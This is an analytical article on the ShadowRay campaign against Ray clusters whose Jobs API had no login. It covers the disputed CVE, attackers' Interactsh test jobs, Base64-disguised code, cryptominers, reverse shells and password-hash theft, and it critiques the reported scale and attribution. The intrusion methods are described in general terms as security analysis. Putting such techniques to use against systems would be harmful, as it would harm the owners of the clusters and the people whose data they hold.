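# ShadowRay: the 2023–2024 attacks on exposed Ray clusters

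## Ray's job interface and the dispute over its missing login, August to December 2023

In March 2024, the security firm Oligo gave the name ShadowRay to a series of break-ins at clusters running Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python and AI work over many machines. The intruders got in through the Jobs API, which programs use to run code on a Ray cluster. The API had no login, and the clusters' owners had left it reachable from the public internet. Researchers had reported the missing login to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, in August 2023. Anyscale said Ray was working as intended, so the flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, was marked "disputed". According to Oligo, many of the tools that warn companies about vulnerabilities did not report it as a result.

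### How a job reaches the cluster

The largest AI models do not fit in the memory of one machine, and coordinating many machines by hand takes specialist skill. Ray automates that coordination. Researchers introduced it in *Ray* (2017), a paper on distributed computing for AI, with funding from the US National Science Foundation and gifts from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. *Chrono::Ray* (2026), which applies Ray to mechanical simulation, describes how a programmer marks an ordinary Python function and Ray passes it to a scheduler, which finds a free machine, moves the data there and handles failures. The same program runs on a laptop or on a cluster, a group of machines, called nodes, that run as one system.

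That convenience made Ray popular. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023) names OpenAI, Spotify, Uber, Netflix and Instacart among its users. The security consultancy Bishop Fox (2023) counted about five million downloads of Ray's container image, a packaged copy of the software.

According to Ray's overview of the Jobs API, a job consists of a command that starts a program and a description of the files and packages the program needs. Users can submit a job from outside the cluster. According to Ray's reference pages, the command-line tool and the Python library both send an ordinary web request to a job server on the head node, the machine that coordinates the others. The head node also hosts the Ray dashboard, a web interface for inspecting the cluster, and anyone who can reach the dashboard can reach the Jobs API. After receiving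 a job, the cluster starts the program, and the scheduler spreads the program's functions over the nodes. The job runs until it finishes or fails, even if the submitter disconnects.

Ray is designed to allow remote code execution, which is usually the worst thing a security flaw can permit. Anyscale warns in Ray's *Security* page that the dashboard, the Jobs API and Ray Client, a service for interactive work, give "complete access" to the cluster and the machines under it. Ray does not check whether the code it receives is malicious, so it runs hidden malware the same way it runs a training experiment. Only a login or a network barrier could keep out strangers' jobs, and Ray had no built-in login for jobs until 2025. Anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could therefore do whatever the owner could do there. An intruder might also gain access beyond the cluster. Bishop Fox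 pointed out that in a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, Ray's nodes had full permissions by default over the account's rented machines and storage.

### From private notice to public entries

Bishop Fox found the problem on 22 August 2023 and reported three flaws to Anyscale on 28 August, including the missing login. According to Bishop Fox's timeline, Anyscale acknowledged the vulnerabilities the next day, though given what followed, it probably acknowledged only the report. Bishop Fox allowed 90 days before publication, a common practice that gives vendors time to prepare a fix.

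In the same weeks, Bryce Bearchell submitted two reports about the missing login to huntr, independently of Bishop Fox. Huntr, run by the AI security company Protect AI, pays people for finding flaws in AI software. On 30 August Bearchell submitted a variant that concerned another of Ray's interfaces. Huntr closed the first two reports because Anyscale said the behaviour was by design, which removed one of the two channels that might have publicised the flaw.

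On 16 November, Protect AI (2023) published other Ray flaws, having told the makers of all the tools in its monthly report at least 45 days earlier. Three CVE entries for Ray appeared that day, which GitLab's advisory database describes in *CVE-2023-6019* (2023), *CVE-2023-6020* (2023) and *CVE-2023-6021* (2023). The first flaw let an outsider insert operating-system commands into a web request to the dashboard. The other two let an outsider read any file on the server, one through a directory of static files and the other through the log interface. Bishop Fox observed that Protect AI also released a ready-made attack module that exploited the open job interface, without listing the missing login as a vulnerability. The module was therefore public before the missing login had a published CVE entry.

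Bishop Fox published its findings on 27 November, and the CVE entry for the Jobs API flaw, CVE-2023-48022, followed on 28 November. Another entry, CVE-2023-48023, covered a flaw that let an outsider make the cluster fetch any web address, which Bishop Fox had used to obtain cloud credentials. Two days later Anyscale replied to all five entries in a blog post, *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It wrote that it had fixed four of the five, all except the Jobs API flaw, and had merged two of those fixes into Ray 2.8 before the entries appeared. Ray 2.8.1, released on 1 December, included the other two.

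### Whose boundary?

Anyscale called all five "bugs" rather than vulnerabilities because, it said, Ray's purpose is to provide arbitrary remote code execution as a service. It used the command-injection flaw as an example. The company said that executing code from a malformed web request was clearly a mistake, which it had fixed. But it argued that the flaw gave no additional privilege, because anyone who could send that request to the dashboard could already use the dashboard to run the same code, by design.

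Anyscale did not consider the missing login a bug. It argued that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, so whoever runs Ray is responsible for keeping untrusted machines, and above all the public internet, from reaching it. The company had considered adding a login but held back for fear that users would rely on it too heavily. They might get what Anyscale called a "facade of security" and leave the network open. Anyscale acknowledged in the post that reasonable people could differ, and that a login could be useful in some settings as one of several layers of defence. It promised to add one in a future release but gave no date.

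Anyscale's point about privilege is correct for the four companion flaws, or at least for the one the company worked through, but only because the Jobs API was open. If submitting a job had required a password, a way to run commands without one would have been a serious vulnerability. The missing login made the command-injection flaw redundant, but that does not mean the missing login was harmless. To argue that it was, Anyscale had to rely on its claim about the boundary, that anyone who can reach the cluster counts as trusted because the operator has already decided who can reach it.

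This design is coherent, and it predates the dispute. Dark Reading's report of 28 November 2023 quotes Ray's documentation as requiring a safe network and trusted code, and an older, undated edition of Ray's *Security* page already advised against public-facing ports. But that edition is hard to reconcile with the worry that a login would give users false assurance. In it, Ray's maintainers conceded that a secured network is "not always feasible" and offered an optional password for Redis, a data store that Ray then relied on, while cautioning that the password did not replace a firewall. They judged then that partial protection with a warning was better than none. Anyscale offered no evidence in its post that a login would make users careless, and its promise to add one suggests that it did not regard the danger as decisive.

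Bishop Fox pointed out that Ray required no login by default, so anyone with access to the dashboard could submit and delete jobs, read sensitive information and take control of every node. Ray's documentation described an optional mode in which the machines authenticate one another with certificates. Bishop Fox noted that even in this mode, an administrator could not give some users permission only to view and others permission to run code. Berenice Flores Garcia, a consultant at the firm, told Dark Reading that an attacker needed only network access and some basic Python.

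None of this contradicts Anyscale's factual claims. Bishop Fox also gave users much the same advice as Anyscale, which was to isolate the cluster and, if people had to reach the dashboard from elsewhere, to put a login in front of it with separate software. But Bishop Fox showed that without a second barrier, a single mistake in a network setting was enough to let an attacker take over the whole cluster.

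Four months later, in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Oligo reported that many templates on the code-sharing site GitHub for setting up Ray in the cloud made the dashboard listen on every network connection the machine had. Combined with forwarding of outside traffic, this could put the dashboard on the internet by default. Oligo added that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, also encouraged people to expose the dashboard. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the Jobs API or the CVE entry.

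Oligo overstated the problem when it wrote that the dashboard "always" listens this way. Ray's quickstart guide shows that starting Ray without extra options makes the dashboard available only at the local machine's own address, which outsiders cannot reach. Only particular ways of deploying Ray exposed it. Oligo also did not say how many templates or experts it meant, and it sells software that monitors running systems for attacks of this kind. Still, its observation weakens the most important part of the boundary argument, because Anyscale had made operators responsible for the boundary, and operators who followed common instructions removed it.

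In April 2024, Ray's *Security* page made "platform providers", meaning whoever supplies the machines, responsible for securing the network. Some now do this, including Red Hat, which restricts network access to Ray clusters by default in its OpenShift AI product. SecurityWeek reported in November 2023 that another machine-learning tool, H2O-3, also required no login and was exposed to the network on installation.

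The CVE Program's rules did not settle who was right. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), in force at the time, gave no strict definition of a vulnerability. The organisations that assign CVE numbers had to agree if a maker called something a vulnerability, but if the maker denied it, they could still list any reported flaw that had a negative impact. Under the current, firmer *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), assigners should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly those that permit direct exploitation, but may make an exception for defaults that are both consistently well documented and widely known. Anyscale could fairly claim to meet the documentation condition, but Oligo's conversations, though thin evidence, suggest that the default was not widely known. The new rules do not apply retroactively, so they do not change the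 2023 entry.

### What "disputed" did to the warning

A disputed CVE is an entry whose status as a vulnerability is contested. Under the 2020 rules, when an authoritative source such as the maker questioned whether a flaw was a vulnerability, the catalogue marked the entry as disputed and added a note giving the reason. The entry stayed in use, whereas a rejected entry is withdrawn. The CVE Program (2022), which takes no side in disputes, adopted a policy that closely fits Anyscale's situation. It covers cases in which an outside researcher reports a flaw, the maker believes the product behaves as intended, and the available information cannot prove either view.

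MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the official record from the organisation that manages the catalogue, follows this pattern. It states that a remote attacker can run arbitrary code through the job interface, then gives Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. The tag was still there when MITRE updated the record in December 2025. Members of the CVE Board explained in *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the program's podcast We Speak CVE, that such tags can be temporary or indefinite.

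The label is rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of that board, counted 126 disputed entries among the 31,103 numbered for 2023, about 0.4 per cent. He reads the label as a sign that people disagree, and thinks a security team could study a year's disputed entries within a few days.

Companies commonly learn of flaws from scanners, programs that list the open-source packages in use and compare them with databases of known vulnerabilities. Oligo reported that many scanners ignore disputed entries. SecurityBrief UK quotes a critic of the catalogue, Dr Hovsepyan, who complains that doubtful entries almost never disappear and that the result is "noise that organisations mistake for signals". Users stop paying attention to a scanner that raises too many false alarms, and leaving out disputed entries is an easy way to reduce them.

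CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the Jobs API flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker can exploit it over the network, with little difficulty and without an account or any user's help, and can then read, alter or shut down everything. The score measures how bad an attack would be and has no effect on the "disputed" label, which concerns whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability at all. A tool that drops disputed entries will therefore drop this one despite its high score.

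Oligo calls the result a "shadow vulnerability", meaning one that static scans do not show but that can still lead to a breach. The company named no scanners and published no tests of them to support its claim about "many". It did give one example that others could check. Google's open-source vulnerability database, OSV, had no entry for the flaw when Oligo looked in 2024. OSV now has an entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), with a field that marks it as disputed. Red Hat's internal tracking record, *Bug 2387122 (CVE-2023-48022)* (2025), dates only from August 2025. Red Hat gave no reason for the delay, and the "disputed" label may have had nothing to do with it.

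Removing the label would not have fully fixed the warning. Bishop Fox's first advisory swapped the CVE numbers for the missing login and the request-forgery flaw, and Dark Reading repeated the error before Bishop Fox corrected it on 4 December. CISA's annotation still classes CVE-2023-48022, the missing login, as a request-forgery flaw, very likely because of the swap. The CVE record also lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, so a scanner that matched only those exact versions would have missed 2.8.1, which also had no login.

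## What the intruders did, September 2023 to March 2024

Oligo Security reconstructed the break-ins largely from traces the intruders left. A Ray cluster keeps a history of its jobs, which strangers can read if the cluster is exposed. The researchers found the attackers' jobs in that history, and found miners and live connections to the attackers on the machines. They described these findings separately and published no full timeline for any single cluster, so the order of events in a typical break-in is partly inference. The attackers probably began with a harmless test to check that a machine would run their commands, then installed a miner or opened a reverse shell, a connection from the compromised machine that lets the attacker type commands on it. Some may have done both.

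### A test that reported back

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, suggests that the attackers could have found the clusters by scanning public internet addresses for Ray dashboards. Oligo did not report how they found them. Because the Jobs API required no password, the attackers could try submitting a job to any dashboard they found.

The test job that Oligo examined contained a short Python program that only looked up an internet domain name. Computers use these lookups to find a site's numerical address. The request goes to a server responsible for the name, and anyone monitoring that server can see it. The name in the test job belonged to a free public server for Interactsh, an open-source testing tool. According to its maker, ProjectDiscovery, Interactsh generates web addresses for its users and alerts them when a target contacts one. Oligo says the alert gave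 the attackers the address of the machine that had run their job. If no alert came, the job had probably failed. By sending the same test to many clusters, the attackers could build a list of those that ran it.

Security testers use Interactsh in the same way, so a company that noticed the lookup on its network could have mistaken it for legitimate testing. The attackers also did not need a listening server of their own that an investigator could trace. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the first attempts to abuse the tool on 18 April 2021, two days after its release, and recorded about 32,200 Interactsh hits in its web-filtering data between March and September of that year. It warned that attacks could follow such test traffic and that defenders would find the traffic hard to simply block.

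They also disguised the program by encoding it in Base64, which turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), the campaign's entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, wrongly describes the code as "Base64-encrypted". Encryption requires a key, and anyone can decode Base64 without one. Still, the encoding would have hidden suspicious domain names from a filter that searched jobs for them, and an administrator glancing through the job list would have seen only a jumble of characters. Ray also routinely runs unfamiliar Python code, so one more short program did not stand out.

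A callback of this kind does not prove an attack, since a researcher hoping for a bug bounty might send the same job and leave the same trace. Oligo had better evidence: most of the clusters it identified and reported already had miners or reverse shells on them, which no honest tester would have installed.

### Mining on other people's processors

Cryptomining earns coins by doing enormous numbers of calculations. An intruder who mines on someone else's cluster avoids paying for the hardware and electricity, which can easily cost a home miner more than the coins are worth.

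Oligo found three kinds of mining software: XMRig, NBMiner and Java-based miners for a coin called Zephyr. XMRig and NBMiner are freely available and also have legitimate users. The attackers ran some copies of XMRig only in memory, without saving the program to disk. Oligo did not explain why, but the security firm SOCRadar wrote in *ShadowRay Campaign Exploits Critical Ray Framework Vulnerabilities to Compromise AI Workloads Globally* (2024) that this makes miners harder to detect and remove. Many antivirus tools look mainly for malicious files, and a program that exists only in memory has no file to examine. Restarting the machine erases the program and much of the evidence, but on an exposed Ray cluster the attacker could submit the job again.

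The clusters attracted intruders because most of their nodes had graphics processors, chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at once. AI training and some kinds of cryptocurrency mining need this ability. The chips were also expensive and scarce in early 2024. Oligo noted that Nvidia's website had sold out of the A6000, a model Oligo had seen on one of the compromised machines.

But graphics processors were probably not the clusters' only appeal. NBMiner runs on them, while XMRig is best known for mining Monero, which, like Zephyr, uses a calculation designed for ordinary processors. The attackers therefore seem to have used whatever processors a cluster had. Oligo did not report how much of the mining ran on each type.

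Most miners join a pool, which combines many people's computing power and shares out the coins, because a person mining alone may wait a very long time for a reward. The mining program needs the pool's address and the account to credit. According to Oligo, the command that started the miner usually included these details, even the attacker's username and password. The researchers traced one such command to a Zephyr pool with a public leaderboard, where the attacker's account ranked 148th out of 3,216, within the top 5 per cent.

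The ranking is good evidence that the mining worked on a fair scale, but weaker evidence of how much the attackers earned. Oligo published no earnings for the account, and a high rank in a pool full of hobbyists need not mean a large income. Some of the account's computing power may have come from machines unrelated to Ray, and the same attacker or others may have mined elsewhere under other names. The leaderboard identified only an account, which Oligo did not connect to a person.

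### What was taken and what was within reach

Besides using a Ray cluster's processors for mining, a job can often read the passwords and tokens that the owner's programs use to reach other services. Companies commonly leave these in files or in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Many of the machines also held a history of earlier commands, which could include secrets the owners had typed. Oligo published a long inventory of what it found, but it cited a record of the attackers taking something for only one item, password hashes.

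Oligo saw in the job history that the attackers had several times successfully run a job that printed the file where Linux keeps password hashes, the scrambled forms it stores in place of the passwords themselves. Attackers cannot unscramble a hash directly, but they can guess passwords, scramble each guess the same way and look for a match. They can do this on their own machines, where no login screen limits the number of attempts. This method finds weak passwords quickly but may never find strong ones. Oligo did not say how many hashes the attackers got. Some of the files may have been useless to them, since cloud machines often have no accounts that use passwords.

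Oligo found the other secrets on compromised clusters. It said an attacker with the credentials for a company's production databases could quietly download everything in them. On some machines, the attacker could also have altered the data, or encrypted it and demanded a ransom.

The private SSH keys would have let an intruder spread to other machines. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote machine, and a private key takes the place of a password. Companies often create many machines from one template, so a key found on one may work on the others. SOCRadar described one of Oligo's screenshots as showing credentials that gave access to every machine in a cluster on Amazon's cloud.

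Oligo also listed access to cloud accounts at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Lambda Labs, and noted that many clusters ran as root, the Linux administrator account. Root gives full control of a machine but not necessarily of the cloud account used to rent it. Whether an intruder could also rent more machines or open the company's storage depended on the machine's cloud permissions, which were broad by default in the Amazon installations Bishop Fox had described.

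If a company ran Ray on Kubernetes, access to the Kubernetes control interface could let intruders run their own software on other machines and read the secrets stored there. According to SOCRadar, another of the screenshots showed that the program that manages Ray on Kubernetes had administrator rights.

Oligo found service tokens, secret strings that let a program act on an account, for four companies. With an OpenAI token, a thief could use the company's models at the victim's expense. Oligo reported the OpenAI tokens through the company's bug bounty programme. A token for Stripe, a payment processor, could let a thief sign real transactions and empty the account. With a Slack token, a thief could read an organisation's internal messages and post to some of its channels, where employees would have little reason to distrust the posts. The tokens for Hugging Face, a site where organisations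 share AI models, gave access to private collections and allowed the holder to replace the models in them. Anyone who later downloaded a replaced model would get the thief's version, so the theft could harm people who had never used Ray.

Oligo documented no emptied Stripe account, copied database or fraudulent OpenAI bill, but the job history is an incomplete record of what the attackers did. It covers only what they did through jobs, not commands they typed into a reverse shell, and an intruder could also delete jobs. The owner of a compromised cluster would have been wise to treat every secret on it as stolen and replace it, even without proof that anyone had used it.

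Later accounts often did not distinguish what the attackers could reach from what they took. SecurityWeek wrote that attackers were stealing database credentials, SSH keys and service tokens along with the password hashes. VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads* mostly described what the attackers "could" do with each item. Oligo is partly responsible for the confusion because it introduced its inventory by saying that a "trove" of sensitive information "has been leaked".

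### Did anyone steal or alter a model?

The same confusion affected reports about AI models, with more alarming claims and thinner evidence. Oligo wrote that the attackers had compromised "AI production workloads", meaning the programs that train models or answer users' requests. It said an attacker with this access could steal a model, reduce its accuracy or corrupt it during training. In its captions, SOCRadar mentioned a screenshot of a model handling a live user request and noted that an attacker could have changed the request or the answer.

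These are reasonable descriptions of what an intruder could do with full control of the machines, but Oligo did not identify any model that was stolen or altered. MITRE makes the same distinction in its ATLAS case study, writing that the attackers "could" collect models and "could" use Hugging Face tokens to replace them, but that the researchers "found evidence" of miners and reverse shells.

Other accounts went further. Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* said that the attacks had led to "manipulated models". The OECD's AI incident monitor, in *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024), lists the theft and corruption of AI models among the harms that had already occurred. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated and says that the monitor does not represent its official views. Oligo also made a stronger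 claim in *ShadowRay 2.0*, its report on the renewed attacks of 2025, which said that the first attackers had used the servers to "exfiltrate data from live AI workloads". Oligo's 2024 report shows that the attackers could copy out such data, but its only example is the password hashes.

Oligo might well have missed the theft of a model, because copying one leaves the original in place. Tampering would also have been hard to discover, since it requires comparing the model with a copy known to be clean, which probably only the owner has. But the attackers whose work Oligo could see wanted processor time. They had little to gain from damaging a model, which might have led the owner to investigate and find the miner. Model theft remains possible, particularly by an intruder who left no miner behind, but nobody has published evidence of a case.

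### Staying in, and the question of root access

A firewall usually blocks connections from outside and allows most of those that begin inside. A reverse shell takes advantage of this by making the compromised machine connect to the attacker, who can then type commands and see the results immediately. This is much more convenient than sending jobs. If the owner later blocks outside access to the dashboard but does not look for connections that are already open, the attacker may still be on the machine.

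Oligo found several active reverse shells and said that they gave the attackers persistence. This is true only in a loose sense, because MITRE ATLAS defines persistence as keeping access through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions, and a plain reverse shell ends when the machine restarts. A stolen SSH key fits the definition better. It works until the owner removes it from every machine that accepts it, provided the attacker can reach one of those machines over the network. The attackers had little need for elaborate methods while the dashboard stayed open, since they could get back in the same way.

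Oligo examined the script behind one of the reverse shells. The attackers had used a public service built on open-source code. According to SOCRadar, none of the 59 antivirus scanners on the file-checking website VirusTotal flagged the script. The script tried to obtain root access with sudo, a standard Linux program that lets approved users run commands as the administrator, but failed because the machine did not have sudo.

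This failure looks more like a success in MITRE's ATT&CK entry. MITRE writes that the attackers "downloaded a privilege escalation payload to gain root access", which may describe only what they intended, but does not mention that sudo, the program they needed, was missing. MITRE also filed the episode under a technique that, according to *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation*, involves taking advantage of a programming error. Trying to run sudo exploits no error, because the program is meant to give approved users administrator rights.

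The attackers probably had root on many clusters without needing to escalate their privileges. Oligo reported that many clusters already ran as root. Linux normally lets only root read the file of password hashes, so the jobs that printed that file most likely had root access from the start.

A second item in the ATT&CK entry has even less support. MITRE lists ShadowRay under a persistence technique in which intruders edit the scripts that run whenever someone opens a command shell, to start their own program as well. MITRE's page on the technique, *Event Triggered Execution*, gives examples of malware that edited such scripts, but for ShadowRay it says only that the attackers "executed commands on interactive and reverse shells". Running commands in a shell does not change its start-up scripts, and Oligo reported no such change. Perhaps someone misfiled the item because both descriptions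 involve shells.

The entry cites only Oligo, so it cannot independently confirm either point. MITRE created it in December 2024, and *ShadowRay (C0045)*, the data file for version 19 of ATT&CK, repeats both statements unchanged. Security teams use the catalogue to decide what to look for, so the error might lead them to search for edited start-up scripts and a root exploit, when Oligo's evidence points to unfamiliar jobs and unexplained outgoing connections.

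### One group or several?

Oligo believed the attackers were "probably part of a well-established hacking group". It pointed to the scale of the attacks, the chain of events, and patterns across the compromised clusters that suggested the same people were responsible. An internet address linked to the first miner Oligo noticed had been accepting connections since September 2023, before the flaw was public.

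None of this is conclusive. Oligo did not specify the patterns, and the tools it named are poor evidence that the same group carried out the attacks, because anyone could download the miners or use Interactsh. From November 2023 anyone could also use the attack module Protect AI had released. If the attacks did begin as early as reported, that would suggest some skill but not inside knowledge, since Ray's public documentation explained how to submit a job. A shared mining account or a reused server would be much stronger evidence. Oligo traced one account to the leaderboard but did not say how many clusters were mining for it.

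In September 2024, Colter, Bendelac and colleagues still described the attackers as unknown in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, a summary of the case for MITRE. Two years later, Mascellino (2026) reported in *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* that Oligo had linked a group called TeamPCP to the renewed attacks and to cryptomining infrastructure dating back to 2020. That history would fit Oligo's original suspicion, but a link to the later attacks does not establish who carried out the first ones.

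## How large the campaign was, and the response in 2024

Most later accounts of ShadowRay repeated the figures in Oligo Security's report of 26 March 2024: thousands of compromised servers, seven months of attacks, and hardware worth almost a billion dollars. Oligo did not publish a list of the clusters or its method for calculating the totals, so outsiders can only compare the figures with one another, with what the researchers told journalists, and with other companies' data.

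### Servers, clusters and companies

Oligo's headline refers to thousands of compromised servers, but the text reports hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many nodes. Both can be true if "server" means a node. For example, three hundred clusters of ten nodes each would make 3,000 servers.

Avi Lumelsky, one of the researchers, described a much larger campaign in Help Net Security's *AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024). He said Oligo had observed hundreds of compromised clusters in the previous three weeks, each with one public internet address, and that most contained "hundreds to thousands of servers". Even if there were only 200 clusters and just over half of them had 200 servers each, the total would be more than 20,000 machines. Companies rarely understate their findings in a headline, so Lumelsky was probably speaking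 loosely or thinking of the largest clusters. The Ray dashboard lists a cluster's nodes, so Oligo could have counted them, but it published no cluster sizes.

The number of victims is even less certain. Oligo wrote at one point that thousands of companies and servers were exposed, and at another that hundreds of companies were. It named industries, including education, cryptocurrency and medicine, but no companies. Its researchers were more careful in TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, saying they had seen about 500 exposed addresses, which "could equate to hundreds of organizations", but that it was difficult to estimate the number behind them. Audacy's *Hackers may have breached ‘very well-known, large organizations’ through Slack and OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Forbes, mentions at least three large organisations and dozens of smaller ones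 as possible victims. Perhaps these were the ones Oligo could identify, since the address of a rented machine often shows only which cloud company owns it.

SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* used the better-defined figure, the number of hacked clusters. VentureBeat reported Oligo's largest estimate of exposed companies as a count of compromised ones, writing that attackers had exploited the workloads of "thousands of companies".

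Censys, a company that continually scans the public internet, provided the only outside count from that week. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reports 315 "affected" hosts on 28 March, meaning any host with an exposed Ray dashboard. Censys did not test whether anyone had broken in, and it could not tell which version of Ray each host ran. Usually only the head node's dashboard is visible from outside a cluster, so a cluster of a thousand nodes may count as one host. Censys's 315 is therefore best compared with Oligo's 500 exposed addresses, rather than its thousands of servers.

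Timing could explain much of the remaining gap. Oligo had been watching for weeks, while Censys gave a figure for one day. Cloud machines often get a new address when they restart, so a count over weeks can include the same cluster twice. Some owners had probably closed their dashboards by 28 March, after a notice from Oligo or two days of news coverage. Scanners also differ in which ports (numbered entrances for network traffic) they try and in how they recognise Ray.

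Even the figure of 315 may overstate the number of clusters open to outsiders. Censys found a login page on 77 per cent of the hosts, or about 243. Ray had no login of its own, so these pages must have come from other software. Censys did not say whether that software stood in front of the dashboard, in which case it may have kept outsiders away from the Jobs API, or only ran on the same machine and gave Ray no protection. Censys also ranked Afghanistan second among the affected countries, ahead of the United States, which is odd for AI computing and may mean that some addresses were wrongly located or belonged to decoys.

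"Hundreds of compromised clusters" is the count most consistent with the others. Intruders had already entered most of the clusters Oligo reported, and most of 500 would be at least 250. But nobody has published a list showing how much Oligo's compromised clusters overlap with Censys's exposed hosts, and the number of companies can't be calculated from these counts.

### Seven months or five weeks

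Oligo wrote that attackers had been exploiting the Jobs API flaw for seven months and that some machines had been compromised for at least that long. But the first miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024, 34 days before the report. Oligo arrived at seven months by looking up an address linked to that miner and finding that the address had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023.

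Oligo did not make clear whether this address belonged to the compromised cluster or to the attackers, and the record does not date a break-in either way. If it was the cluster's address, the record shows that the cluster was exposed in September, but an exposed cluster can go untouched for months. If it was the attackers' address, the record shows only that somebody had a server running there. The interval is also slightly shorter than claimed, since 5 September to 26 March is 203 days, a little under seven months.

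Oligo was more cautious about the record itself, writing that the breach "might have started" before the flaw became public. Accounts soon became less cautious. Lumelsky told Help Net Security that, to Oligo's knowledge, the attack had started seven months earlier. SecurityWeek wrote that criminals had been exploiting the missing login since at least September, and MITRE, citing Oligo, lists the campaign as "first seen" in September 2023.

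If the attacks began in September, attackers were using the flaw more than two months before its CVE entry appeared. TechTarget asked whether this made it a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has had time to fix it. Oligo's researchers said they did not consider it one. Bishop Fox had told Anyscale about the missing login eight days before the record of attacks begins.

Oligo may have had better evidence than it published. Ray records when each job starts, so a malicious job from the autumn of 2023 in one of the job histories would have shown that the attacks had begun by then. The published evidence includes no such job. It supports about five weeks of mining but doesn't rule out an earlier start.

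### Almost a billion dollars

Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. It did not show its calculation, but shortly before the estimate it mentioned that renting a machine with graphics processors from Amazon could cost as much as $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year:

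$1,000,000,000 ÷ $858,480 ≈ 1,165

Hundreds of clusters could easily contain 1,165 machines, but those machines are unlikely to have all been the most expensive kind. The one graphics processor Oligo named, Nvidia's A6000, is a workstation model, not one of the data-centre chips for which Amazon charges the most. If the average machine cost $10 an hour, it would take about 11,400 machines to reach the same total.

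A full year is also too long a period to assume. If attackers had controlled all 1,165 machines for the 203 days since 5 September, renting them at Amazon's top price would have cost about $556 million. For the 34 days since the first known miner, it would have cost about $93 million.

None of these sums measures what the attackers earned or what the victims lost. Mining usually earns far less than the machine costs to rent. A company that had already rented a cluster would have paid the same bill with or without a miner, unless the miner caused the cluster to add machines. Its losses would have been slower work, the cost of cleaning up, and any harm from stolen secrets. Oligo did not estimate these losses.

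The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* described the estimate as the value of the machines and computing power, but six months later Colter and colleagues wrote in their summary for MITRE that the "user cost" of hijacked machines and computing time had been almost $1 billion. Oligo had not claimed such a cost.

### The claim to be first

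Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) describes an attack very similar to ShadowRay, although Oligo called ShadowRay the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads "through vulnerabilities in modern AI infrastructure". The earlier attack targeted Kubeflow, an open-source toolkit for running machine-learning work on Kubernetes. In April 2020, Microsoft's security team noticed the same suspicious package of software on tens of clusters. It contained XMRig, one of the miners Oligo later found on Ray clusters.

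Most of the affected clusters ran Kubeflow, so Microsoft inferred that the attackers had got in through it. By default, Kubeflow's dashboard was reachable only from inside the cluster. Microsoft believed that some users had opened it to the internet for convenience, which allowed anyone who found it to start programs on those users' machines.

A second wave followed a year later. Weizman (2021), in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow*, reported that miners had appeared on many Kubeflow clusters at the same time in late May, which suggested that the attackers had scanned for targets beforehand and kept a list. They ran the miners inside official packages of the popular machine-learning library TensorFlow, which would not look out of place on a Kubeflow cluster. On each cluster, they installed one miner for ordinary processors and another for graphics processors.

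The Kubeflow attacks were much like the ones Oligo documented on Ray. In both, owners left a powerful dashboard open to the internet, and strangers could use it without a password. Microsoft called the Kubeflow exposure a configuration mistake, but that does little to separate the two cases, because Anyscale also described the exposed Ray clusters as misconfigured. If Ray's missing login was still a vulnerability, it is hard to see why an open Kubeflow dashboard was not. The attackers' aims were also similar, since the Kubeflow attackers wanted the processors for mining, and mining was most of what Oligo documented on Ray.

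The claim might be true in a narrower form, that ShadowRay was the first reported campaign to use a flaw with its own CVE entry in an AI framework, but it spread in a broader form. The R Street Institute think tank's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* called it reportedly the first campaign observed in the wild that targeted AI workloads. In 2025, Oligo itself dropped the reference to vulnerabilities and wrote of the "first known attack campaign exploiting AI workloads in the wild". The Kubeflow attacks contradict both of these broader claims.

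### Looking for a second witness

Oligo sells monitoring software, so it had a commercial reason to present the attacks as large and new. In its report, the company argued that tools which only examine code could not detect such attacks, recommended runtime monitoring, which watches programs as they run, and invited readers to book a briefing. Still, Oligo's screenshots of the malicious jobs and the mining account on the public leaderboard are good evidence that the break-ins happened. Oligo is the only source for their scale.

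Much of the apparent confirmation comes from Oligo itself. Censys counted the exposed dashboards itself, but it took the "thousands of compromises" from Oligo and its account of the stolen secrets from The Record, which was summarising Oligo. Anyscale wrote that Oligo had contacted it claiming to have evidence of malicious exploitation, but added no evidence of its own. An Anyscale spokesperson told TechTarget that, to the company's knowledge, no customers had reported related malicious activity. But Anyscale's hosted service had a login, so the lack of reports from its customers is weak evidence about what happened to people running the free version themselves.

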